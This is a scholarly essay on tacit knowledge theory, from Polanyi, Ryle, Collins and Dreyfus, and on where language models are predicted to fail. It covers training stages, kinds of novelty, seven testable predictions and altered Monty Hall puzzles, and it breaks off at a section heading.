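# Tacit knowledge theory and the failures of language models in novel situations

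## Tacit knowledge, language models and three kinds of novelty

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses without having stated it, whether or not anyone could state it. A cyclist's balance is an example, and so is a laboratory's way of setting up an instrument, if nobody thought to write it down. The idea matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn mostly from text. If much of what people know was never written down, these systems might lack it, and the lack might show in situations unlike any people have written about. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but answering it requires being fairly exact about what "tacit" means, what a model learns from, and what counts as new.

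### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and a few years later he put the idea in its best-known form, that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is a familiar face. People can pick out a friend at a glance, yet any description they could give would also fit many strangers. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used that likeness only as one clue among others.

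Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what a person attends to from what a person relies on. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on its details without attending to them. The same goes for skills. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead.

One objection is that scientists can study how cyclists balance and publish the answer. Polanyi granted that such studies recover part of a skill, but replied that the cyclist could ride before anyone had made the study. He also pointed out that a teacher's instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to get from the words to the act, and that in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher did not manage to say. So "cannot tell" means only that the knower cannot put the knowledge into words. It leaves open whether somebody else could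 work it out, or whether a machine could learn it without a description. Face-recognition software, for example, learned from labelled photographs without anyone describing the faces to it.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) held that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true. A witty person knows how to make good jokes and spot bad ones but cannot give a recipe for either. Ryle called the opposing view, that people who cannot state their rules still follow them silently and fast, the "intellectualist legend". On this view, as he described it, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook by it, and every thoughtful act is two acts, a bit of theory and then a bit of practice.

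His main argument against the legend runs like this:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consult a rule for doing it.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. The chef may pick the wrong recipe, or misjudge what "a moderate oven" means in this kitchen.
3. So to consult the rule intelligently, the person must first consult another rule, about which rule to use and how to use it.
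4. Consulting that further rule intelligently requires yet another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then begin to act intelligently. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

Philosophers have challenged Ryle's regress argument for over seventy years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* collects the main replies. Carl Ginet observed that a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, but does so automatically, without first thinking of that proposition or any other. If people can use a fact without first contemplating it, the regress stops. On this reading, Ryle refuted the idea that people must consult a fact before acting on it, but knowing how might still be a kind of knowledge of facts.

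Brian Weatherson's later version of the argument is harder to dismiss and more useful here. A person can know several true maxims and show intelligence, or a lack of it, in choosing which one to apply to a case. If that choice always drew on a further maxim, the regress would start again. Defenders of the factual view answer that an action can be evidence of know-how even if know-how didn't guide it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. That may save their definition, but the practical difficulty remains, because however long a list of rules is, something other than the list has to apply them.

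None of this shows that a machine cannot have know-how. The regress is a problem for a system that must look up a rule before every step. A system whose training has disposed it to respond in certain ways doesn't look anything up, so it avoids the regress, as people do. But Ryle required more than good performance. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, yet he would call neither intelligent, because he thought intelligence includes a readiness to detect and correct one's own lapses. Researchers can test a machine for this readiness, but only outside the routine it has rehearsed.

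### Collins's three kinds

Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists pass skills to one another. He thinks Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" conflates three things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates them by what makes each hard to put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but nobody has. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, may never have made the effort to write it down, or may not realise what someone else needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences".

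His standard case is the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The successful laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people who already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with them.

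One thing the visitors picked up was the length of a wire. Collins explained much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), that the lead from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long lead has too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) for the laser to fire. Builders who had seen a working model copied its awkward metal frame, which held the heavy capacitor up near the electrode. Builders with only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Their lasers did not work because the diagram, though correct, showed only which components to connect and not how long the wires should be.

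Secrecy played some part overall. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing and never enough to let anyone else do it. But secrecy did not cause the failures over the lead. Those builders did not know that its length mattered, so they could not have asked about it. Builders could also make the opposite mistake and think a detail mattered more than it did. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes because it had gathered from colleagues that the shape must be very exact, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

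The point about the lead has now been published in a magazine that anyone can read. Relational tacit knowledge stops being tacit once somebody notices it and writes it down, and readers can then learn it without a visit.

Writing knowledge down does not always convey all of it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed physicists in Glasgow who were trying to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. Western groups had failed for most of twenty years. The Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, with a Russian colleague working beside them. Some of what he showed them could be stated in a sentence, such as hanging the crystal from a much shorter thread. But although the Moscow group had written in their book that a fatty film on the thread, such as pork fat, was important, they could not specify how much to use. A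 Glasgow physicist who had learned to judge the amount told Collins he went by a "feel for what's enough".

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and brain that people cannot acquire from a description. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Collins thinks that science can in principle describe such skills, but that people's bodies react too slowly for them to follow instructions for balancing while they are falling over. He suggests that a cyclist on the Moon might have time to follow the instructions, because a bicycle would fall over more slowly there. A machine with quicker reactions than a person might not face this obstacle.

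Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people learn it only by taking part in the group's life, a process Collins calls socialisation. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the 2010 book, stresses that Collins literally locates the knowledge in the society, whose members' brains are connected somewhat as neurones are within a single brain. The rules of a language are the chief example. Cycling in traffic also takes collective knowledge as well as balance, because the rider has to judge what drivers in that city expect of cyclists. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. What counts as acceptable depends on the people who will eat the bread, and it changes as they do.

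Collins holds that collective tacit knowledge is the only kind that nobody can make explicit, "as far as we can foresee". He says that some genius may find a scientific explanation of the social as soon as tomorrow. The qualification is honest, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any success can count as the unforeseen development.

Collins also insists that real skills usually mix all three kinds, so failure at a skilled task does not by itself show what was missing. A rough test is to tell the person what they may not have been told ("keep that lead short") and see whether they now succeed. If they do, the missing knowledge was relational. If it makes no difference, the problem lies in the body, in the group's unwritten standards, or in the ability to use what one has been told.

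### How developers make a language model

For decades AI researchers worked as if Ryle's legend were true. They interviewed experts, extracted rules and wrote them into programs. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, contrasts this with neural networks, which start from random guesses. When a guess is better than the others, training strengthens the internal connections that produced it, and over many repetitions the guesses become good. A language model is a large neural network, and developers usually train it in three stages.

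The first is predicting text. The developer gathers a huge amount of writing, including code and transcripts of speech, and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The model learns grammar and facts because they help with prediction, although nobody programs them in.

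At this stage, a model learns almost entirely from the written record, meaning text and transcribed speech, although many current models also train on images and sound. A model can learn more from this record than what people have stated. A novelist who could not state the rules for greeting a superior will still have her characters follow them, and a network can pick up the pattern from thousands of such scenes. Knowledge can therefore be tacit without being absent from the written record. English grammar was present throughout the record long before anyone wrote a grammar book, whereas the length of the laser lead was missing from it in 1971.

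There are still gaps, and one of them is systematic. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge develops mainly through talk within closed groups of experts. They count e-mail between people who know each other as talk. Experts later write down some of this knowledge, but never all of it. A model that builds on the literature is therefore least reliable when a field is new.

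The second stage trains the model on human preferences. A model trained only to predict text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers have people write example answers for it to imitate. They have other people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, then use these comparisons to train a separate scoring model. In the common form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))), where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers, so equal scores mean an even chance. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. Other models often do some of the rating, following written principles.

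This stage adds information that is not in the existing written record. A rater can see that one reply is tactless without being able to explain why, and the choice still affects the weights, so the model picks up some tacit judgement. This transfer is limited, however, because a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not the reason, and it covers only situations that somebody thought to include. Collins describes such human intervention as socialising the model "retrospectively", after it has already acquired its language, whereas a child learns language and a sense of right and wrong together, in a family. The order may matter less than he thinks, but the model certainly takes no part in the raters' lives.

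The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes a program that has to pass a set of tests. It makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. Developers use the same procedure for longer tasks, in which the model operates software and receives the results of its actions. At this stage the model learns from its own attempts, and it may find methods that no one has written down or thought of. Collins makes a similar point about programs that master chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves.

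The limitation is that somebody has to define success precisely enough for a machine to check it. That is easy for a proof or a sum, but Collins says nobody can write down such a definition for the baker's tolerance. Developers who want to train on judgements like this therefore have to go back to human raters, or to models that imitate them.

After training, the model can still take in new information from its input, such as the user's message, documents or search results. This input can supply a missing fact, provided someone knows that it is missing.

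### Three kinds of novelty

People who say that language models fail "in novel situations" may mean quite different things. Ryle's chef can illustrate them.

Suppose a cook has a recipe for four and seven guests are coming. Perhaps nobody has cooked this dish for seven, but the same method works. This is a new instance of a familiar question. Most sentences people say are new in this sense, so a language model that could handle only exact repeats would be of little use.

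Now suppose he is making his usual soup, which he thickens with flour, and one guest cannot eat gluten. The order is almost the same as always, but the usual soup would make the guest ill. The question differs from a familiar one in a single decisive detail, perhaps only one word, and the strong resemblance makes it easy to give the ordinary answer. Collins and Thorne call it "overshadowing" when a settled body of writing so dominates a model's response that the model gives the usual answer even though a small change in the question has made that answer wrong.

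A changed detail that matters looks no different from one that does not. The number of guests also changed, but that required only arithmetic. To tell the two kinds apart, a person has to know which details matter, and people tend to leave that unsaid. The laser builders, for example, had a familiar circuit with a longer wire, and the wire's length mattered.

Finally, suppose the chef has to cook in orbit, for the first crew ever to try it. Water will not stay in the pan, hot air does not rise, and nobody has decided what a good meal would be under these conditions. This is a new kind of situation, because he has no recipe to adjust and must work out which questions to ask before he can answer any. Engineers have written plenty about how liquids and heat behave without gravity, and he can draw on that. So this sort of novelty depends heavily on what a person already knows. A problem that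 is new to cooks may be routine for engineers, and someone with enough background may be able to break it into familiar parts. The border between kinds of novelty is blurred, and people who disagree about a model's abilities are often drawing it in different places.

Machine-learning researchers call an input "off distribution" when it differs in kind from anything in a model's training or testing. The distribution is the range of inputs that occurred there and how often each occurred. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) argues that a model can predict only where its data are representative, and that complex systems never yield representative data. He counts every organism, family and conversation as a complex system. By that standard almost everything people do is off distribution, so the term no longer distinguishes small talk from the first days of an unknown disease.

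Even under a more modest definition, an outsider can rarely show that a question is off distribution for a particular model. The leading developers do not publish their training data, and they disclose even less about the later stages of training, for which they may have commissioned thousands of similar problems. A searchable copy of the data would be of limited help, because a question that does not appear word for word can still appear in paraphrase, in another language, or as the same problem about different objects. A question that was new in spring may also be in the training data by autumn, because people discuss it online and developers collect what they write.

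If an investigator writes questions after a model's training has ended and keeps them private, the model cannot have memorized those exact questions. They may still be new instances of a familiar kind of question. Investigators may also reason in a circle, calling an input off distribution because the model failed on it and then using that label to explain the failure. To avoid this, they have to state what is new about a question before seeing the model's answer.

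## What the theories predict for language models

A theory of tacit knowledge is testable on language models only if it predicts where they will fail. Most of the theory predates these models and criticises another kind of machine, so its predictions for them have to be inferred. The two most important critics are Hubert Dreyfus and Collins. Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued that no set of rules can determine what is relevant in a situation. Collins argues that a machine trained on the internet has still not grown up in a society.

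### Dreyfus on relevance

Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a computer to acquire common sense once programmers had given it a few million facts. Dreyfus (2007) replied in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the real problem was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation, not storing them.

One version of this difficulty is called the frame problem. When something changes, a program that stores a description of the world has to work out which of its facts still hold. If someone moves a cup from the table to a shelf, the coffee in it moves too, and the walls stay the same colour. A person never considers the walls, but a program that has to check each fact to see whether it is relevant will spend most of its time on irrelevant ones. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem more broadly, as the difficulty of explaining how any "non-magical"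 system, including a person, manages to act on what is relevant in its context.

Minsky's remedy was a data structure he called a frame. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and lists what is normally true there. But a program has to recognise that the situation is a birthday party before it can use the right frame. Programmers proposed to handle such complications by putting another frame around the first, as Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* recounts. Dreyfus answered that the program would then need another frame to tell it when to apply the new one, which is the same regress that Ryle described for maxims.

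In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everything that people know and assume everyone else knows. One fact was that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is also in Washington. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, pointed out that such a program gets slower as it gains facts, because it has more to search. By contrast, the more people know about a subject, the more easily they find the point that matters.

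Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty with a baseball manager who has a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager sends in a substitute batter, who hits the winning home run. The owner complains that the substitute had a lower batting average than the player he replaced. The manager answers that the substitute hits better in day games, and this was one. The owner replies that he hits worse against left-handed pitchers, and this pitcher was left-handed. They could go on like this indefinitely, and adding more facts to the computer would not help. To know which facts matter, the manager has to see what sort of situation he is in, and to see that, he has to recall past situations that resemble it in the ways that matter. Dreyfus called this the circularity of relevance.

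The example is weaker than he thought. A statistician with records of many thousands of turns at bat can fit a formula that weights each factor, without deciding beforehand which factors count. Training a neural network does much the same on a larger scale. The circle is a problem for a programmer who must choose the relevant facts by hand, but not obviously for a system that learns the weights from examples.

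Dreyfus himself thought that a sense of relevance is a kind of know-how that people build up by living among things and other people. Someone entering an ordinary room ignores the dust unless he is there to clean it, and the windows until the room gets hot. In a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room, the same person might know every fact about the furniture and still not know what to pay attention to. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu about some societies in which a person who receives a gift must give something back. Giving back an identical object at once is an insult, because it amounts to refusing the gift. Members time their gifts correctly without consulting a rule. Someone who has mastered the custom can even introduce a new kind of gift, and the others will recognise that it was right.

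Neural networks looked promising to Hubert Dreyfus because they need no rules. But in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, raised a doubt. A network is supposed to treat new inputs as it treated earlier ones of the same type, but they argued that the examples alone don't settle what counts as the same type, because any set of examples fits more than one pattern. The series 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, and with 7 if the steps grow by one. People mostly agree on which continuation is reasonable. The brothers thought a network would share that judgment only if it also had human needs and emotions and something like a human body.

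Dreyfus later added that a network trained by a teacher cannot recognise when what it has learned no longer applies. His example was the 1973 oil crisis, a change so large that even the teacher might not know the new right answers. This is the closest he came to predicting how systems behave outside their training distribution.

### Collins on growing up in a society

Collins and Dreyfus both criticized hand-written programs first because, until about 2010, most attempts to reproduce human thinking took that form. These programs were also easy to criticize, because they leave out whatever people cannot or do not state. A neural network can learn unstated patterns, so the critics needed a new argument against networks.

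Before he makes a prediction, Collins concedes that the new machines are undergoing something "much closer to human socialisation". They can learn new rules for themselves as a society changes, whereas hand-written rules go out of date. Collins and Thorne even count the success of neural networks as a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because it came from embedding machines more deeply in human language.

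His earlier research also commits him to conceding that a language model's lack of a body is no great handicap. He holds that people can acquire most of the understanding that goes with a practice by talking at length with those who do it, without doing it themselves. He calls this interactional expertise. Though he is a sociologist, after decades among physicists who study gravitational waves he twice passed for one of them in a test in which he answered questions alongside real physicists. On his account, language models fall short because they lack the right kind of talk.

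Collins divides socialisation into three stages: small children learn to speak in the family, schoolchildren learn to write and begin to pick up specialist knowledge, and adults learn a profession from its members. He argues that a language model starts somewhere in the school years, with written language, and skips the family. He thinks this matters because a family restricts what a child hears. The parents call the same object by the same name every time, and he speculates that this is how a child first gets the idea that some statements are true. Research groups also restrict whom they listen to, for a similar reason. On the internet, by contrast, every opinion is available, and people with eccentric views often post the most.

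He thinks this explains why language models write so well and are so unreliable about facts. Nearly everyone who writes online is fluent, so a system that learns what is usual learns to be fluent, but these writers agree much less about what is true. To show that the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, he imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the whole internet. The baby is conscious, but it would not form a stable picture of the world either.

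Collins's evidence is weaker than his argument. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it listed six books as his. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. A referee objected that a later version no longer made these errors. Collins replied that the developers might have added a check against lists of books, and that nobody could judge the improvement without knowing how they had achieved it. His reply is fair, but the original errors have a simpler explanation than the model's lack of a childhood. A model that usually gives an answer will often give a wrong one about a book it has seen mentioned only a few times. Developers also discard much of the internet's text before training and give more weight to sources they trust, which serves, to a small extent, the role Collins gives to families and research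 groups.

He does allow that machines might overcome this limit if they could understand speech and recognise objects, because someone could then try bringing one up in a family, as psychologists once tried with chimpanzees. Current models can largely do both, but nobody raises them in a family.

### The case that networks have tacit knowledge of their own

Other writers hold that training already gives a network unstated knowledge. The most careful version starts from a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses it to place tacit knowledge between two extremes. At one extreme, a program has a rule written in its database, where a programmer can read it. At the other, a system's behaviour merely fits a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may fit the rule that pointed ears mean a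 cat, but it may equally fit the rule that slit pupils mean a cat, and its answers alone do not show which of these, if either, it relies on. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, if the rule is not written anywhere inside it but some internal structure does the rule's work. He set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
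- **Causal systematicity.** A single internal mechanism handles all the inputs that depend on the same fact. If a system sends every question about the Eiffel Tower's location through one mechanism, it passes. If it has memorised a separate answer to each wording, it fails.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs about the same thing share some feature that leads them to the same mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical part that could cause the network to process them in the same way. Budding replies that language models turn words into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. She relaxes the condition because a model can process similar inputs in the same way even if they are not identical.

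Testing for causal systematicity requires an experiment, because two systems may give the same answers by different means. Budding draws on one that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a language model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence about a familiar fact, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain middle layers mattered most. They then altered the weights in those layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases of the targeted sentence and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if a single mechanism produced the answer to all the paraphrases. If the model had merely memorised sentences, only the targeted sentence should have been affected.

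Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and others changed the model's answers about unrelated facts. Another group found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. The model tested was also an early one.

This result is further from Collins's argument, because Davies's definition concerns how a system stores what it knows, whereas Collins asks whether people ever stated it. People have often written down where the Eiffel Tower is. The experiment shows that a network can hold a well-known fact in an unstated form, but not whether it can hold anything that people themselves leave unstated. Grammar is a better example for Budding's side, because most speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state, and she notes fairly robust evidence that language models represent those rules.

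In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues by contradiction that no set of human-readable rules can describe everything a language model does. Such a set would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules taken from human experts, and expert systems have proved weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that whatever makes language models better must lie in what such rules cannot capture.

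The appeal to history is the weak step, because it shows only that the rules people actually wrote fell short. A set of billions of rules, each of them readable, might match a language model, and nobody has tried to write one. The argument therefore supports only a more modest claim, that language models are better because of things nobody managed to write as rules. Even that claim is a problem for Collins and Dreyfus, since it means that a machine has picked up unstated knowledge without living as people do.

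Cheng also disputes Collins's view that people are merely too slow to use a description of a bodily skill. Cheng's counterexample is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the wear on his blade, each of which affects the others. Cheng concludes that writing such knowledge down is impossible in principle. This seems wrong, because engineers routinely write equations for quantities that all affect one another, though they cannot reduce those relationships to a manageable list of if-then rules. Cheng's comparison of training to an apprenticeship is more convincing. An apprentice watches, tries, is corrected and eventually gets it right without being able to explain how.

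Neither Budding nor Cheng makes a forecast about failures, but their view implies one. If training extracts unstated knowledge from examples, as it does with grammar, then failures should decrease as training improves. The remaining failures should occur wherever a task is long or hard, or examples are scarce, whether or not the knowledge it requires is tacit.

### Seven predictions

Some claims about language models cannot go into a list of predictions because no result would count against them. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only people can make commitments and answer for them, so a model's words count as correct or justified only when people treat them that way. He acknowledges that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy" his criterion, because it concerns a position in society, not an ability. He may be right about responsibility, but he doesn't predict what a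 model will get wrong.

Smith has the opposite problem because he believes that AI will "forever" fail at tasks including managing a company and reading medical scans. No number of failures can establish such a claim, since a single success would refute it. When he wrote, hospitals were already using software to read some kinds of scans.

The seven predictions below are more modest. Some of them sharpen what their authors wrote, so that a test could go either way.

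| | Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models fail on kinds of question that nobody has yet discussed in writing, and recover once people have discussed them. | Collins and Thorne | Models answer such questions well before any discussion appears, or still fail long afterwards. |
| 2 | Models repeat the famous answer to a well-known question when a small change has made it wrong. | Collins and Thorne | Models do as well on altered famous questions as on equally hard questions that resemble nothing famous. |
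| 3 | Models miss unstated conditions, meaning facts that nobody mentions because everyone takes them for granted. | Dreyfus | In new scenarios, a model's choice changes when the tester removes the condition, and not when the tester changes something irrelevant. |
| 4 | Models do well where the rules are fixed and a machine can check the answers. | Collins; Collins and Thorne | Models keep failing at such tasks, or do equally well where success is a matter of judgement. |
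| 5 | Models misjudge what an expert community would take seriously. | Collins and Thorne | On unpublished work, models agree with experts as closely as the experts agree with one another. |
| 6 | Text does not convey bodily skill. | Collins; Smith | A learner with only written instructions performs as well as one who has practised. |
| 7 | Models cannot tell when a rule should bend and when it should hold. | Collins; Dreyfus | In new cases, a model makes the exceptions that competent members of the group would make, and no others. |

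Predictions 1 and 2 come from the same paper but differ on how writing affects models. Under Prediction 1, models can answer a question they once failed because people have since written about it, whereas under Prediction 2, which describes overshadowing, they fail an altered puzzle because people have written so much about the original. The two are compatible, because an altered puzzle is a new question until people start to discuss it. But together they make it easy to explain any result afterwards. Collins and Thorne, who compared models with people on their own puzzle, attribute later improvement to new writing or to developers' manual corrections. A tester can rule out both explanations only by keeping the questions private.

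A right answer is not enough to test Prediction 3, because a model may produce it by following a fixed pattern. In an example Lenat collected, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," the word "it" refers to the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it," the word refers to the window. Neither version states that people want dogs and smash glass. A program that always chose the dog would get the first version right without using this knowledge, so a tester needs both versions.

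Both sides expect Prediction 4 to hold. Collins expects machines to far outstrip people at law examinations, and to threaten to do so in parts of chemistry and molecular biology where scientists agree on the procedures and the work consists of trying huge numbers of variations. Collins and Thorne call such fields hypernormal science. Anyone who believes that training is what matters will expect the same, because developers can train a model for as long as they like on answers that a machine can check. Success at mathematics or chess therefore does not favour either side, but models' performance elsewhere would help to decide between them.

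Prediction 5 concerns the choices scientists make every day about what to read, since most of what they could read is not worth reading. A simple search can be a poor guide. Collins has published about 250 items, but Google Scholar credits him with 503, and most of the extra ones are unknown to him. A model might do better by considering the journal and the author's reputation, much as physicists did when Collins asked them about a paper from the fringe of their field. To test whether a model can judge the work itself, a tester has to remove these clues and allow for frequent disagreement among experts.

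Prediction 6 applies only to machines that learn a physical skill from descriptions, without practice. Smith quotes a list of tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus, in a proposed bet, said no AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. It includes riding a mountain bike along forest trails and looking after children in an unfamiliar house. A robot that learned to ride through practice would not refute the prediction. A failure at babysitting would be hard to interpret, because babysitting takes social judgement as well as physical skill. For people, the prediction follows almost directly from the definition of somatic tacit knowledge, but it is an open question whether a machine can learn more from a description than people can.

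Prediction 7 rests on a distinction that Collins drew with the philosopher Martin Kusch between actions that can be done with the same movements each time and actions whose movements must vary with the situation. A soldier can salute again by repeating the same movements, but the right way to greet someone depends on who is there and what has just happened. Collins and Thorne note that the same greeting in the wrong setting can seem hostile, foreign or mad. Collins adds that following a rule often includes knowing when to break it. A fair test therefore has to include both cases where the model should follow the rule and cases where it should make an exception. With only one kind, a model could do well by never making exceptions or by always making them.

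The opposing forecast, that failures shrink and do not cluster, needs a separate test. Improvement over time does not favour it by itself, because Prediction 1 also implies that models recover once people have discussed a question. A tester would need pairs of new tasks that people find equally hard, one of which depends on knowledge that people state and the other on knowledge that they take for granted. If models do worse on the tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, and the gap persists from one generation to the next, the result would support the critics. If there is no gap, or it soon closes on questions that nobody has published, the result would support the opposing forecast.

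### The record on expert systems and chess

The critics were right about hand-written programs. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Early programs did well in small artificial settings, such as a simulated table of blocks, where the programmer had decided in advance what could be relevant. According to Dreyfus, the trouble began when researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories and found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. Expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields but never became a general method.

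Cheng counts this history as large-scale confirmation of Polanyi. It is good evidence, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus report a rival explanation from the mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field in the early 1970s. He blamed the number of possible combinations of facts, which grows explosively as a program learns more. On that account, the programs lacked computing power, and their knowledge might have been adequate. The approach still failed after computers became vastly faster, which favours Dreyfus. However, the result concerns programs that, unlike language models, contain only what people stated.

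Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. As Collins explains it, Dreyfus reasoned that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, whereas a program has to calculate moves and replies, whose number multiplies with every step. To be sure of winning, it would have to calculate to the end of the game, which would take a computer larger than the universe. But to beat a grandmaster, a program needed to look only a little further ahead than the programs of Dreyfus's day, provided it could also estimate the strength of a position.

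Collins says that Dreyfus was "not as wrong as it appears", because he reasoned from what people knew at the time, and because his argument helped to show that the winning machine did not play as people do. This is generous, because Dreyfus was forecasting who would win. He may have been right about how grandmasters play, but he assumed that a machine without their way of seeing would lose to someone who had it.

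His forecast for neural networks has fared badly too. In 1992 Dreyfus thought they were probably just getting their "deserved chance to fail", and wrote that nobody had any idea how to make a network generalise as people do. Language models now answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, which is far more than he expected. But he was right to give the narrower warning that a network may learn a different pattern from the one its designers intended. He illustrated it with an unverified story about an army network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Budding describes a documented case, in which researchers found that a successful image classifier recognised horses by a watermark on the horse photographs. Nobody had noticed, because the test pictures carried the same watermark.

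Predictions 3, 5 and 7 rest on the inference that a machine that hasn't acquired a form of judgement the way people do will lack it. That inference failed in chess. Predictions 1 and 2 are based on how the models themselves learn, so the chess result gives less reason to doubt them.

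## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Collins and Thorne tested two predictions about language models by changing the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that people have explained in print many times. Prediction 1 is that models fail on questions nobody has yet discussed in writing, and Prediction 2 is that they give famous answers to altered questions.

### Monty Hall and the glass doors

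The puzzle takes its name from the host of an American television game show. One of three doors hides a car, and each of the other two hides a goat. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat, then offers the contestant the remaining closed door in exchange for door A. Many people think it makes no difference, but switching doubles the chance of winning the car:

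| Where the car is | Chance | Door the host opens | Contestant stays with A | Contestant switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1/3 | B or C | gets a goat's rival, the car | gets a goat |
| Door B | 1/3 | C | gets a goat | gets the car |
| Door C | 1/3 | B | gets a goat | gets the car |

Staying wins the car in one row of the table and switching wins it in two, so the chances are 1/3 and 2/3. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010), which credits this result to a 1975 article by Steve Selvin, states that it depends on the host knowing where the car is, so that he can and will reveal a goat. Many tellings of the puzzle leave this condition out. If the host opened door C at random and happened to find a goat, doors A and B would be equally likely to hide the car.

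In 2023 Colin Fraser, a data scientist, gave ChatGPT the puzzle with glass doors. The contestant can see the car and should choose it, but ChatGPT still advised switching to door B. About a year later, models were answering correctly. Collins and Thorne presume, without having checked, either that people had discussed Fraser's version online and ChatGPT picked up the answer in training, or that developers added it by hand.

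Collins then tried his own version, in which the doors were opaque but the goats left a trail of dung on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. This is a problem for Prediction 1, since probably no one had written about that version. Collins and Thorne take the result as a sign that the new understanding was robust, and admit that how ChatGPT managed it "remains a puzzle". Perhaps the discussion of glass doors had taught the model to check whether the contestant can tell where the car is before working out any odds, but applying that lesson to a trail of dung would still take more than repeating what people wrote about glass.

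Success on one altered version did not guarantee success on another. Mind Matters (2025) published an exchange in March about a game with only two doors. The contestant picks door 1 and the host shows a goat behind door 2, so the car must be behind door 1. ChatGPT labelled this a variation of the Monty Hall problem, went through the usual calculations and produced a nonsensical answer.

### After the apocalypse

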